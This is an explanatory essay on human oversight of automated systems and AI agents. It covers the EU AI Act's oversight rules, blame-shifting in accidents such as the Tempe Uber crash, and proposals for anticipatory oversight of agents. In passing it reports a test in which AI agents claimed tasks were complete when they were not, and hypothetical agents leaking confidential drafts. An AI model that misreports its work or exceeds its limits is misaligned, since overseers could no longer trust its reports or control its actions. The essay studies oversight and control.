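Companies usually show that they meet EU product rules by following harmonised standards, which are voluntary technical specifications. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The Commission ordered standards for high-risk AI in May 2023 from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

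The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. The German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), appeared on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October. The draft addresses several matters that the Act leaves open, including how quickly an overseer must react, overload, and cases where real-time intervention is technically impossible. It distinguishes continuous monitoring from intervention after an alert and from review after the event. It also covers testing for automation bias, which goes beyond the awareness that Article 14 requires, and ways to keep reviewers of biometric matches independent of each other.

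The draft is limited in a way that matters for the dispute about Article 26, because DIN describes it as intended primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It also specifies measures for deployers to carry out, but it is more a guide for the software company than for the supermarket chain, which decides how many CVs the recruiter has to check.

CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to speed up their work by skipping the final formal vote on AI standards that receive a positive response at the comment stage. They would then address any comments only in the next version. If they do this with the oversight standard, its test for automation bias might become official before it is corrected, even if an expert pointed out in September 2026 that it was too easy. Cost also limits public scrutiny, since DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft. On 27 November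 2026 the EU Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how the standards bodies work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Official guidance is incomplete too. On 19 May 2026, more than three months late, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Under the draft, human involvement "has no effect on the classification", as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) points out. An employer therefore cannot escape the high-risk rules by having a person approve each result, which removes one incentive to appoint reviewers for show. Guidelines on the duties themselves are planned, according to HumanXAI (2026). In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued a guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

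### Weapons, vehicles and AI agents

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its recitals describe international law as the more appropriate framework for lethal force, which leaves autonomous weapons to the talks in Geneva. The Act does apply if a police force adopts a surveillance drone built for an army.

Article 14 does not directly govern most vehicles either. Cars come under separate type-approval rules, and the EU is to add matching requirements to those rules later. Machinery has been in a similar position since the 2026 amendment, and the Commission must adopt equivalent requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. Whether the hospital's driverless shuttle counts as a vehicle or a machine, the rules for its attendant will come later, from other legislation.

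The Act does not exempt AI agents, but many fall outside its high-risk list, as an agent that repairs software usually does. The list does cover agents that shortlist job applicants. The Commission's draft guidelines could make more agents high-risk. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, reads the draft as treating a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its documentation consistently limits or excludes high-risk uses. Data Protection Report adds that a company that builds its own agent to sift CVs can take on a provider's duties.

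It is less clear how anyone would oversee such an agent as Article 14 describes. It might read applications, write to referees, compare their answers and book interviews, taking hundreds of small steps an hour. Baum and colleagues point out that the usual models of oversight assume identifiable moments when a person can intervene. They argue that a person could instead set the agent's rules beforehand, along with the conditions under which it must call someone in, and that this is arguably in line with Article 14. Their case rests partly on counting the stage at which a person gives the agent its task and limits as part of its operation, so that rules set then would still be oversight "during the period in which they are in use".

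Article 14 partly supports them, because it allows measures built in before sale and requires the overseer's abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". But it also requires that someone be able to override the agent "in any particular situation". A recruiter who learns on Friday that the agent wrote to an applicant's current employer on Tuesday had the formal power to override it but no chance to use it, unless the agent's rules required it to ask first.

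Recording every step would not solve this. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can satisfy the Act's separate duty to record events without showing that effective oversight was possible. An entry reading "email sent, 10:42" would prove that the agent wrote to the employer, but an investigator would also need to know whether the applicant had permitted the contact, which rule the agent applied and whether anyone could have stopped the message.

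## The case against relying on people to intervene as the system acts

Some critics of oversight rules think most overseers are as badly placed as the recruiter who learns on Friday what an agent did on Tuesday. They want institutions to prove that a system and its oversight work before anyone uses the system. Others, who focus on AI agents, propose that people do most of their overseeing before the agent starts and after it finishes.

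### Forty-one policies on human oversight

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, as when a judge decides whether to follow a recommendation to release a defendant. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasize that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice. The other seven, including the EU expert group's Guidelines, call for "meaningful" human involvement. None requires an agency to test beforehand whether its staff can provide this oversight.

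Green thinks most of the research suggests that people can't be relied on to intervene as a system acts. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to pick out its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is good is harder than making one. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

Ineffective oversight also does harm, on this view, because it makes a bad system easier to adopt. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they exercised discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this incoherent, because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to show it to judges if it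 may not change any.

The contradiction is less strict than that, since a score can influence a sentence without determining it. But the court had little evidence that judges can give a score the right weight. It worried about errors and bias in the software, and a judge's discretion doesn't make the software more accurate.

Better overseers would not answer every objection either. Someone who objects to police facial recognition as a form of mass surveillance would still object if officers caught all its false matches. Green points out that effective oversight would make such a system harder to oppose.

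### Who takes the blame

Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief said the investigation had failed, not the technology. By the chief's own account, the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to deploy the system.

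In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for people in the officers' position, who take the blame for a failure they had limited control over and so protect the technology's reputation. The European Group on Ethics also used the term.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) explains that they had been misled by their instruments, which showed the valve as closed and could not show whether water still covered the core. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. A presidential commission later described systemic problems at the plant, but wrote that "except for human failures" the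 accident would have been a minor incident.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows how certification rules can direct blame at the operator. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The nose rose so high that the computer rejected the reading and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. According to Elish, an autopilot counts as working correctly under the certification rules if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to recover, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have malfunctioned.

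Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses after technicians typed commands quickly, and newspapers reported a computer error. Elish suggests that they blamed the computer partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already established the manufacturer's fault. The technicians also had no sign of a malfunction except patients who said they felt pain. Elish's cases are a handful of famous accidents, seen mostly through the American press, so they show that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

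A person in a crumple zone can still be at fault. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver had also been looking down. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. Under Green's rule for such cases, which seems fair, operators should not be immune, but how accountable they are should depend on whether anyone could reasonably expect them to do what the job required.

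Newer systems put more people in this position. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who gets the blame for missing a medical chatbot's dangerous recommendation, because checking the chatbot has become the nurse's job. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes an operator in a disaster who has to approve a casualty's triage category but cannot check it. The paper suggests that logs should record what the operator could see as well as what they decided. Such a log would have helped the operators at Three Mile Island, and it would expose an operator who had the right information and ignored it.

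### Making the institution prove its case

Green proposes "institutional oversight", under which an agency must justify a high-stakes system in writing and then win public approval for it. Green does not want to let algorithms decide alone.

The agency first checks whether the use is one that no safeguard could make acceptable. Green would put police facial recognition in this category. If the use is permissible, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm. Where the algorithm is reliable and the decision follows fixed rules, software can do most of the work, and too much human involvement may make the results worse. Where the decision needs discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should also decide alone unless trials show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

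These trials would test people and software together. Developers would start with laboratory tests on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then test the officials who would use the system. Once the system was in use, the agency would keep monitoring it, for example by checking whether officials override the algorithm more often for one racial group. The report would then go to the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018, and its departments need the city council's approval before they use any.

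A public hospital following this procedure for its driverless shuttle would have to stage emergencies and count how often the attendant stopped the shuttle in time. The attendant in the windowless office would fail the first trial. Green's rule goes further than the EU's AI Act, which does not expressly require such a trial.

The proposal has drawbacks. Green cites evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants, so a heavy burden of proof will sometimes leave decisions to a biased official when a program would do better. Laboratory trials may also overstate how well people oversee algorithms, because participants know they are being watched and that the session will soon end. And a city council can approve a bad system. Even so, the people who choose the system would have to defend that choice before anything went wrong, which would make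 it harder for them to blame the operator afterwards.

### What a fallible person can still do

Evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, counts against the more sweeping versions of this scepticism. Staff on the county's child welfare hotline decide which calls need an investigation. Since August 2016 a program has helped them by scoring most cases from 1 to 20 for risk. A technical fault gave some cases the wrong score, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the program when its score was wrong. This was true even of the highest-risk cases, where staff needed a supervisor's approval to go against the program's recommendation.

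Allegheny staff followed wrong scores less often but did not catch them all, and many of the errors were mild. Still, staff clearly helped, probably because they had information of their own, including what the caller had said and the family's records. A recruiter with 32 seconds for each CV has the documents but hardly any time to read them. Green acknowledges the Allegheny result and sets it against a larger body of less encouraging studies.

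A person can also be useful without catching errors as they happen. If a program stops someone's benefits, that person needs somebody who will listen and can reverse the decision. Crootof and colleagues identify many roles for a human in the loop, including justifying decisions and protecting the dignity of those affected. Green objects that a right to human review puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or money to use it. This is true, but it is a reason to make appeals easier. Unlike the attendant watching a moving shuttle, an official who hears an appeal a week later has time to read the file.

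Crootof and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should regulate the whole system of people and machines instead of simply adding a person to it. A careless combination can be worse than either alone, because the person slows the software down and still has to rush to keep up with it.

### The secretary agent

Baum and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents. They imagine the head of a research group who uses an agent to manage professional correspondence. The agent sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines unimportant requests and passes on whatever needs the researcher's attention. It handles dozens of items an hour.

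If the researcher approved each reply, there would be little point in having the agent. Checking its overall results occasionally would save time but miss a great deal. Suppose the agent declines several meetings in one week, each for a good reason, such as a slot that is already taken. Students tend to ask at short notice, while journalists and collaborators book ahead, so most of the refusals go to students who want supervision. The researcher cares about mentoring and would object to this pattern, but no single refusal reveals it. By the time it shows up in a review, the students have gone without help. Confidential work can leak in the same way if the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to one person after another, with a plausible reason each time, and soon half a dozen people have it.

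Baum and colleagues therefore argue for anticipatory oversight, in which people decide before an agent acts what rules and limits it must follow and when it must call someone in. They mean this to supplement intervention while the agent is running, since the rules determine when the agent must stop and ask.

The idea comes partly from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who studied what is left for people to do once a machine has taken over a task. He described five functions of a human supervisor: planning the task, teaching the computer the plan, monitoring the work, intervening when necessary and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest to keep up because attention drifts, and the more a machine does by itself, the less people can monitor it without losing the benefit of automation. Baum and colleagues conclude that the supervisor's effort should shift to planning and teaching before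 the machine acts and learning afterwards.

Managers already work this way with their staff. But Sheridan wrote about physical machines, for which it is usually clear whether something has gone wrong. Managers can also ask employees whether they see why a task matters. People can't rely on such a conversation to correct an AI agent, so the researcher has to write down much of what a human secretary would pick up from colleagues.

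### What goes into the agenda

Baum and colleagues call the resulting document a normative agenda. It states the purposes of the work and which takes priority when they conflict. It sets boundaries, such as allowing the agent to decline interviews but not to send out unpublished work. It gives the values that should guide the agent when the rules don't settle a case, such as the importance of supervising students. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call these values distal reasons. It also lists the conditions for handing a decision to a person, which might include uncertainty, an unfamiliar kind of request, high stakes or a growing pattern of refusals to one group.

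The agent needs values because nobody can list every exception to a rule. For example, it may normally turn down unsolicited requests from the media, but not if the journalist is also an old collaborator of the researcher. A longer rule that covered this case would still have exceptions.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) offers simpler conditions for calling someone in. An agent should stop if a rule prohibits the action outright, the action is irreversible, or the agent is uncertain whether the action is allowed. The irreversibility condition is sensible for deleting files or moving money, but sending an email is also irreversible. Applied literally, the condition would return the researcher to approving every message, so an agenda has to specify which irreversible actions are serious enough to interrupt someone for.

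Many of the entries come from the researcher's roles as supervisor, colleague, grant holder and employee bound by confidentiality rules. Baum and colleagues use this to answer Veluwenkamp's worry that if good reasons apply equally to everyone, a machine's response to them cannot show who is in control. The duty to mentor these particular students belongs to their supervisor, so an agent that responds to it is responding to the supervisor's reasons. This answer works as long as someone has a definite role, and Baum and colleagues accept that their account is limited to such cases.

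An agenda records what the researcher wanted, but it has no effect unless something makes the agent follow it. Training can shape how the agent responds to reasons, limits inside the software can block certain tools, and outside controls can isolate the agent or halt it when it does something prohibited.

### The cycle of specification, action and inspection

The researcher writes the agenda, perhaps after trying a draft on simulated messages, and the agent works within it. The researcher then inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda before the next round. Some inspections might come at the end of the day and others at longer intervals, when patterns across many actions become visible.

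Inspection is partly a way for people to find out what they want. The researcher may not think to write that students come first until seeing who was turned away. Inspection can also uncover cases where the agent had to choose between two values the agenda had not ranked, and it gives students and collaborators a chance to object.

Inspection takes time, though. An agent that handles 36 items an hour gets through 288 in an eight-hour day, and checking each for ten seconds would take 48 minutes. The researcher will need summaries, which raises the question of who writes them. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that an agent's explanations of its own conduct are made up after the fact, and that only records captured at the time by the surrounding infrastructure should count as evidence. Baum and colleagues themselves cite a live test in which agents reported tasks as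 complete when they weren't. The mail server's log is therefore a better basis for inspection than the agent's account. The log can show that students received most of the refusals, but it may not show why, which the researcher needs to know to fix the agenda.

### Answering without being at fault

Suppose the researcher writes a sensible agenda and inspects the agent's work carefully, but the agent still exposes a collaborator's confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. On the usual accounts of responsibility, the researcher neither controlled nor foresaw the harm, so there is a responsibility gap.

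Baum and colleagues deny this, using Kiener's theory of strict moral answerability. Being answerable means owing an explanation to the people affected, which is different from deserving blame. The collaborator may demand an answer even if nobody can reconstruct what the agent did. The researcher might reply that nothing was wrong with the agenda, or that it had a gap they could not reasonably have known about. They might show that the harm fell outside their role, or simply apologise. Blame becomes an issue only if they have neither a justification nor an excuse.

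The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity, in the situation, to respond to the reasons against their action. Kiener replies that people can also have an earlier opportunity to take precautions. The researcher had that opportunity whenever they wrote or revised the agenda, and it was their job to protect confidential work.

This ensures that somebody owes an explanation, but it does not identify anyone to blame, which was the gap that troubled Matthias. Baum and colleagues also leave open who should pay compensation. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* would go further by placing responsibility entirely on the people who configure an agent, with strict liability so that firms cannot use the agent's apparent reasoning as an excuse.

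Both proposals could create new crumple zones, since the person who writes the agenda is often the one nearest to the agent. Baum and colleagues have a partial defence, because the company that supplies the agent can also be answerable, and each party owes a full answer since one party's responsibility does not reduce another's. The researcher in their example also chose to use the agent. An assistant whose employer imposes the agent and dictates most of the agenda has not made that choice, and should not have to answer in the employer's place.

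### Four kinds of failure

Whether the researcher or the supplier must answer depends on what went wrong. Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures, which might look like this in the secretary's case:

- Specification failure: the researcher leaves mentoring out of the agenda. The researcher must answer for it.
- Translation failure: the agenda gives priority to students, but the software reduces this to a crude rule or goes on using last month's version. The supplier must answer.
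- Compliance failure: the software has represented the agenda properly, but the agent sends out the manuscript anyway. This is also for the supplier to answer.
- Inspection failure: nobody notices the pattern of refusals. The researcher must answer if they didn't read the records, and the supplier if the records were unreadable.

In practice, it may be difficult to tell whether the agenda was badly worded or the software failed to follow it. If the agenda says "make time for students where possible" and the agent rarely does, the supplier will blame the wording, while the researcher will blame the software.

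### Moral luck and the illusion of control

Anticipatory oversight produces a lot of paperwork, and an organisation could write agendas and file inspection reports without changing anything the agent does. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre" and admit that their framework makes it easier to detect but doesn't prevent it. The framework requires the agent's behaviour to change when the agenda does. To test this, the researcher could put journalists ahead of students in a simulation and see whether the refusals shift, since the agenda isn't controlling the agent if they don't.

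Another objection concerns moral luck, where people's moral standing seems to depend on events outside their control. Two researchers may write identical agendas with equal care, but only one of their agents meets a case that the agenda doesn't cover. Baum and colleagues reply that their framework redistributes luck but doesn't eliminate it. The unlucky researcher has to explain a harm but can offer an excuse, so bad luck alone doesn't make the researcher guilty. They add that having any role means accepting some luck. That is reasonable for a surgeon or the head of a research group, who gets authority and status in return, but less so for a junior employee.

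A more serious limit is that the account covers only one person supervising one or more agents. It does not yet cover several people sharing oversight, agents that negotiate with each other, or cases where an institution is in charge. The supermarket that sorts CVs and the hospital with its shuttle are both institutions, as are most of the organisations that the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems are meant to govern.

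### When the agenda did not foresee the case

Chin and colleagues hold that staying in control requires the ability to reset goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough different responses to handle whatever gets in the way. Inspection lets the researcher reset the agent's goals, but only between rounds. During a round, the agent itself has to sense when something is outside the agenda.

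Suppose a student writes on Friday afternoon to ask for a meeting that day, and mentions in passing that they may not be coming back. The agenda tells the agent to decline meetings at short notice and to pass on anything unusual. A human secretary would probably pause over the remark. The agent will pass the message on only if it recognises the remark as unusual, and a system can be confidently wrong, like the classifier that treated snow as a sign of wolves. Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models did well on simple ethical examples but struggled to identify the morally relevant details when there were many irrelevant ones. Newer models may do better, but the researcher would have to test that with messages like this one.

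Baum and colleagues expect agendas to be incomplete and rely on inspection to improve them. A revision would help the next student, but not the one already affected. Learning from mistakes is acceptable when the result is a missed interview, but not when someone may die. For high-risk agents, they conclude that organisations should put off using the agent if the agenda, the records and the revisions cannot be made to work properly. They think the evidence on existing agents suggests that this is currently the case. Green similarly would keep a system out of use until an agency had shown that people could oversee it.

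Even an agent that recognises the problem has to refer it to a person. The researcher is in another meeting, has not read the student's earlier messages, and must decide from a two-line alert whether to call.

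## Whether people who monitor automation understand the situation well enough to step in

The agent has at least alerted the researcher. A person on the loop often gets no alert and has to notice in time that something is wrong. This kind of control therefore depends on people staying ready to take over a task while they watch a machine do it. For more than forty years, psychologists and engineers have tested whether people do stay ready, first in control rooms and cockpits and later in cars. The "out-of-the-loop problem" is their term for the loss of understanding and skill in people who watch automation instead of doing the task.

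### Why watching is harder than doing

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account and concerns people who supervise industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they expect a machine to do it better than a person. They then ask the same person to check that the machine is working properly, and to take over in situations they did not know how to automate, which tend to be the hardest.

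Bainbridge gave several reasons why people who monitor automation are badly prepared to step in. Citing earlier experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Skills also fade without use, so an operator who seldom runs the plant by hand will be slow and clumsy when a breakdown forces them to. Operators also need time to get a feel for what the plant is doing. Those who controlled plants by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to do this, but someone who has been glancing at dials when an alarm goes off has only seconds.

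Monitoring also changes how people think. A driver who is steering must constantly decide what to do next and sees the result at once, while a driver who is supervising can look at the same road without using what they see. People generally remember what they work out for themselves better than what they are only shown. A supervising driver also has to keep track of the machine. In lecture slides from 2000, Endsley includes this in the out-of-the-loop problem and adds that people often have a poor mental model of how complex automation works.

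### The paradox of reliable automation

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training. Endsley later described a similar paradox, which she called the "automation conundrum". The more capable and reliable automation becomes, the less likely the people overseeing it are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when it fails. They get little practice and have little reason to keep watching a reliable system.

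Despite this paradox, making a machine more reliable can still make it safer overall. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 hours and its driver catches nine out of ten, so one gets through every 10,000 hours. After an update, the car makes such a mistake only once every 10,000 hours, but the driver has stopped expecting mistakes and catches only half of them. One now gets through every 20,000 hours, half as often as before. A manufacturer that still assumed drivers would catch nine out of ten would predict one uncaught mistake every 100,000 hours, a fifth of the actual rate.

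### Experiments in which the automation fails

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had participants do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions. They varied how much control participants kept, and at some point the program failed. Participants who understood the situation less well took longer to reach decisions after the failure. Those who had kept more control lost less of this understanding. Endsley and Kiris thought the shift from active to passive processing most likely caused the loss.

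In 2014, other researchers combined this experiment with 17 more in a meta-analysis. They divided automation into four stages. In a hospital, for example, a machine may draw attention to abnormal symptoms, diagnose the illness, choose a treatment and then run the pump that delivers the drug. They counted automation as greater if it did more at one stage or extended to a later one. Since the experiments measured very different things, the researchers compared only rankings, using a correlation from −1 to 1, where −1 means that every increase in automation made the result worse.

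More automation improved performance while the machine worked, with an average correlation of 0.51. When it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, those who were used to more automation did worse, with an average correlation of −0.34 across nine experiments. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment alone, the correlation was −0.84.

The trade-off was steepest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. Across the six experiments that included this change, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of them measured that performance, so the figure rests on very little evidence. The correlation fits the idea that people stay prepared by making decisions.

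The results for situational understanding were weaker. Of eleven experiments that measured it, five found that it declined with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it improved. The average correlation was −0.29, only just statistically significant. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), one of the two that found an improvement, tested different levels of automation in a simulated control task. Participants tended to understand the situation better with more automation, but they recovered less well from a failure if the automation had been carrying out the task for them. An experiment on air traffic control found no effect on any measure. In another, people performed worse after a breakdown although their measured understanding had not declined, so lost understanding can't fully explain the worse performance.

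Most of the 18 experiments used students and simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in a reasonably complex system. They think complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should build up design principles from observations of complex work. Performance in real systems could be better or worse than in the experiments, since an experienced crew may cope better than students do, or face failures that no laboratory has simulated. The experiments give good reason to expect trouble when people must suddenly take over from a machine that has been making the decisions, but they do not support the claim that everyone who monitors automation loses track of the situation.

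### How long drivers take to resume control

Research on cars measures the delay more directly, as takeover time, which runs from a warning or a critical event on the road until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. In that time, the driver has to perceive the signal, work out what it means, choose a response, and get their hands and feet into position.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers who have time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so this figure is weak evidence of how fast they could have reacted. In the most urgent situations, the average was 2.25 seconds.

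In comparisons within studies, holding a phone or other device added an average of 1.33 seconds to the time drivers needed to take over. A hands-free task that required looking at something added 0.29 seconds, so part of the delay comes from having to put things down. Drivers were 1.41 seconds faster when a warning included sound than when it was only visual. Age made no consistent difference. Drivers were also a second faster the second time they had to take over. Many experiments test the same people repeatedly, so their averages probably understate how long a driver would take at the first failure after months of trouble-free trips.

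Average takeover times can also hide the slowest drivers, who matter most. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) point out that individual drivers may take much longer than the mean, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Conditions with longer average times also had more variation between drivers. Martens and Zhang add that the meta-analysis measured how fast drivers took over, not how well, so a driver who took the wheel after two seconds but swerved into the next lane would still have a good takeover time. Liang (2025) notes that drivers given more time generally take longer but also perform better.

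Zhang and colleagues discuss two earlier reviews that indicate roughly how much time a distracted driver needs. One judged less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and the other judged ten seconds adequate. Both concern cars that warn the driver. Partial automation, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to keep watching the road, may give no warning.

Whether drivers keep watching is less clear than the laboratory studies might suggest. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the earlier findings as mixed. Some studies, but not all, found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on. Some found that automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same level as in manual driving.

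### The last six seconds in Tempe

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour at night on a dry, lit road, and the pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across it, away from any crosswalk. The car recorded what its software was doing, and a camera recorded where the operator was looking. The US National Transportation Safety Board combined these records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

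| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies them as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that the object will stay still or travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
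| 2.6 | Classifies the pedestrian as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies the pedestrian as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans a path around them | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision that it can no longer steer around, and suppresses braking for one second without an alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up at the road |
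| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes the wheel | Starts to steer left |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software detected something in the road in good time but failed to predict where it was going. Uber's engineers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified the object, it discarded the object's previous positions, so it kept treating a person steadily crossing the road as something new.

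Uber built in the one-second suppression to avoid violent braking for hazards that did not exist. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. If the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software did not brake hard to make the impact less severe. The design then relied on the operator, and the software sounded no alert until the second was over.

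The operator had placed a phone at the bottom of the console, and it streamed a television show throughout the trip. The operator looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, including 23 glances in the last three minutes. On the previous lap, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. The operator told investigators that they had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data did not support this.

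This clearly broke the rules, and it happened only 19 minutes after the operator had last switched the automation on, well within Bainbridge's half hour. But the NTSB called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a system that seldom fails. It said that "humans are very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times.

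### What investigators said about the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. By law, the agency does not assign blame or liability.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to a single operator with a tablet, which allowed the company to run more cars. The tablet made recording easier, but the operator now had to look away from the road to use it and had nobody beside them who might notice if they were using a phone.

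The company already had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. The checks it did make between April 2017 and February 2018 gave it reason to worry, since they caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash, who had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

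Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking, because the two companies thought their radars and braking commands would conflict. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its automatic braking alone prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than ten miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so its results may be optimistic, but a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain also found that the standard car could avoid a dummy or slow down considerably.

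### The time available and the time needed

When the software first detected the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was still in a bend, where drivers do not normally scan beyond their own lanes. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 243 feet away and the pedestrian was in the next lane. Investigators found the street lighting sufficient and the view clear. They estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and start braking.

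The NTSB got the lower figure by allowing 2.1 seconds for the car to stop, which leaves the operator slightly less than two seconds after the bend to start braking. This is a low estimate, because a braking car takes longer to reach the same point than one moving at constant speed. At 44 miles an hour, with the braking that police measured at the site, the car would have stopped in about 70 feet. The operator could therefore have waited about 2.7 seconds after the bend, while the car travelled another 170 feet, and still have stopped in time.

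In the urgent conditions that Zhang and colleagues pooled, drivers took an average of 2.25 seconds to take over, which would have been just fast enough to stop. Drivers holding a device averaged 3.61 seconds, which would have been too slow to stop, although even late braking makes an impact less severe. Looking up one second before impact left no realistic chance of stopping.

These takeover times are measured from an obvious signal. In Tempe, an attentive operator would have had to work out without one that the car was not going to respond to a pedestrian it had apparently had plenty of time to detect. Operators said they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, so seeing one did not prove there was danger. The tablet displayed the route and the car's movement, which would hardly have shown that the software had classified the pedestrian as a vehicle. Uber also expected operators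 to intervene only if a collision was imminent, not merely because the software had misclassified something. An operator who followed this instruction and waited one second after the bend to see whether the car would slow down would have had about 1.7 seconds left to react, less than the average driver needs.

The design therefore depended on an operator who was watching at the right moment, distrusted the car early and reacted at least as fast as an average participant in an experiment. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, which seems right. But Uber needed attentive operators to do this reliably, and the NTSB's conclusion does not establish that they would have.

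A warning might not have solved the problem. In the simulation, Volvo's system would have alerted the driver 2.5 seconds before impact. According to Zhang and colleagues' model, a driver who is looking at something else with their hands free takes about 2.15 seconds to respond to an audible alert in an urgent situation, which leaves about a third of a second for braking. In most simulated cases, Volvo's automatic braking prevented the collision even though it started only 1.4 seconds before impact.

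### A minute to decide about a Tornado

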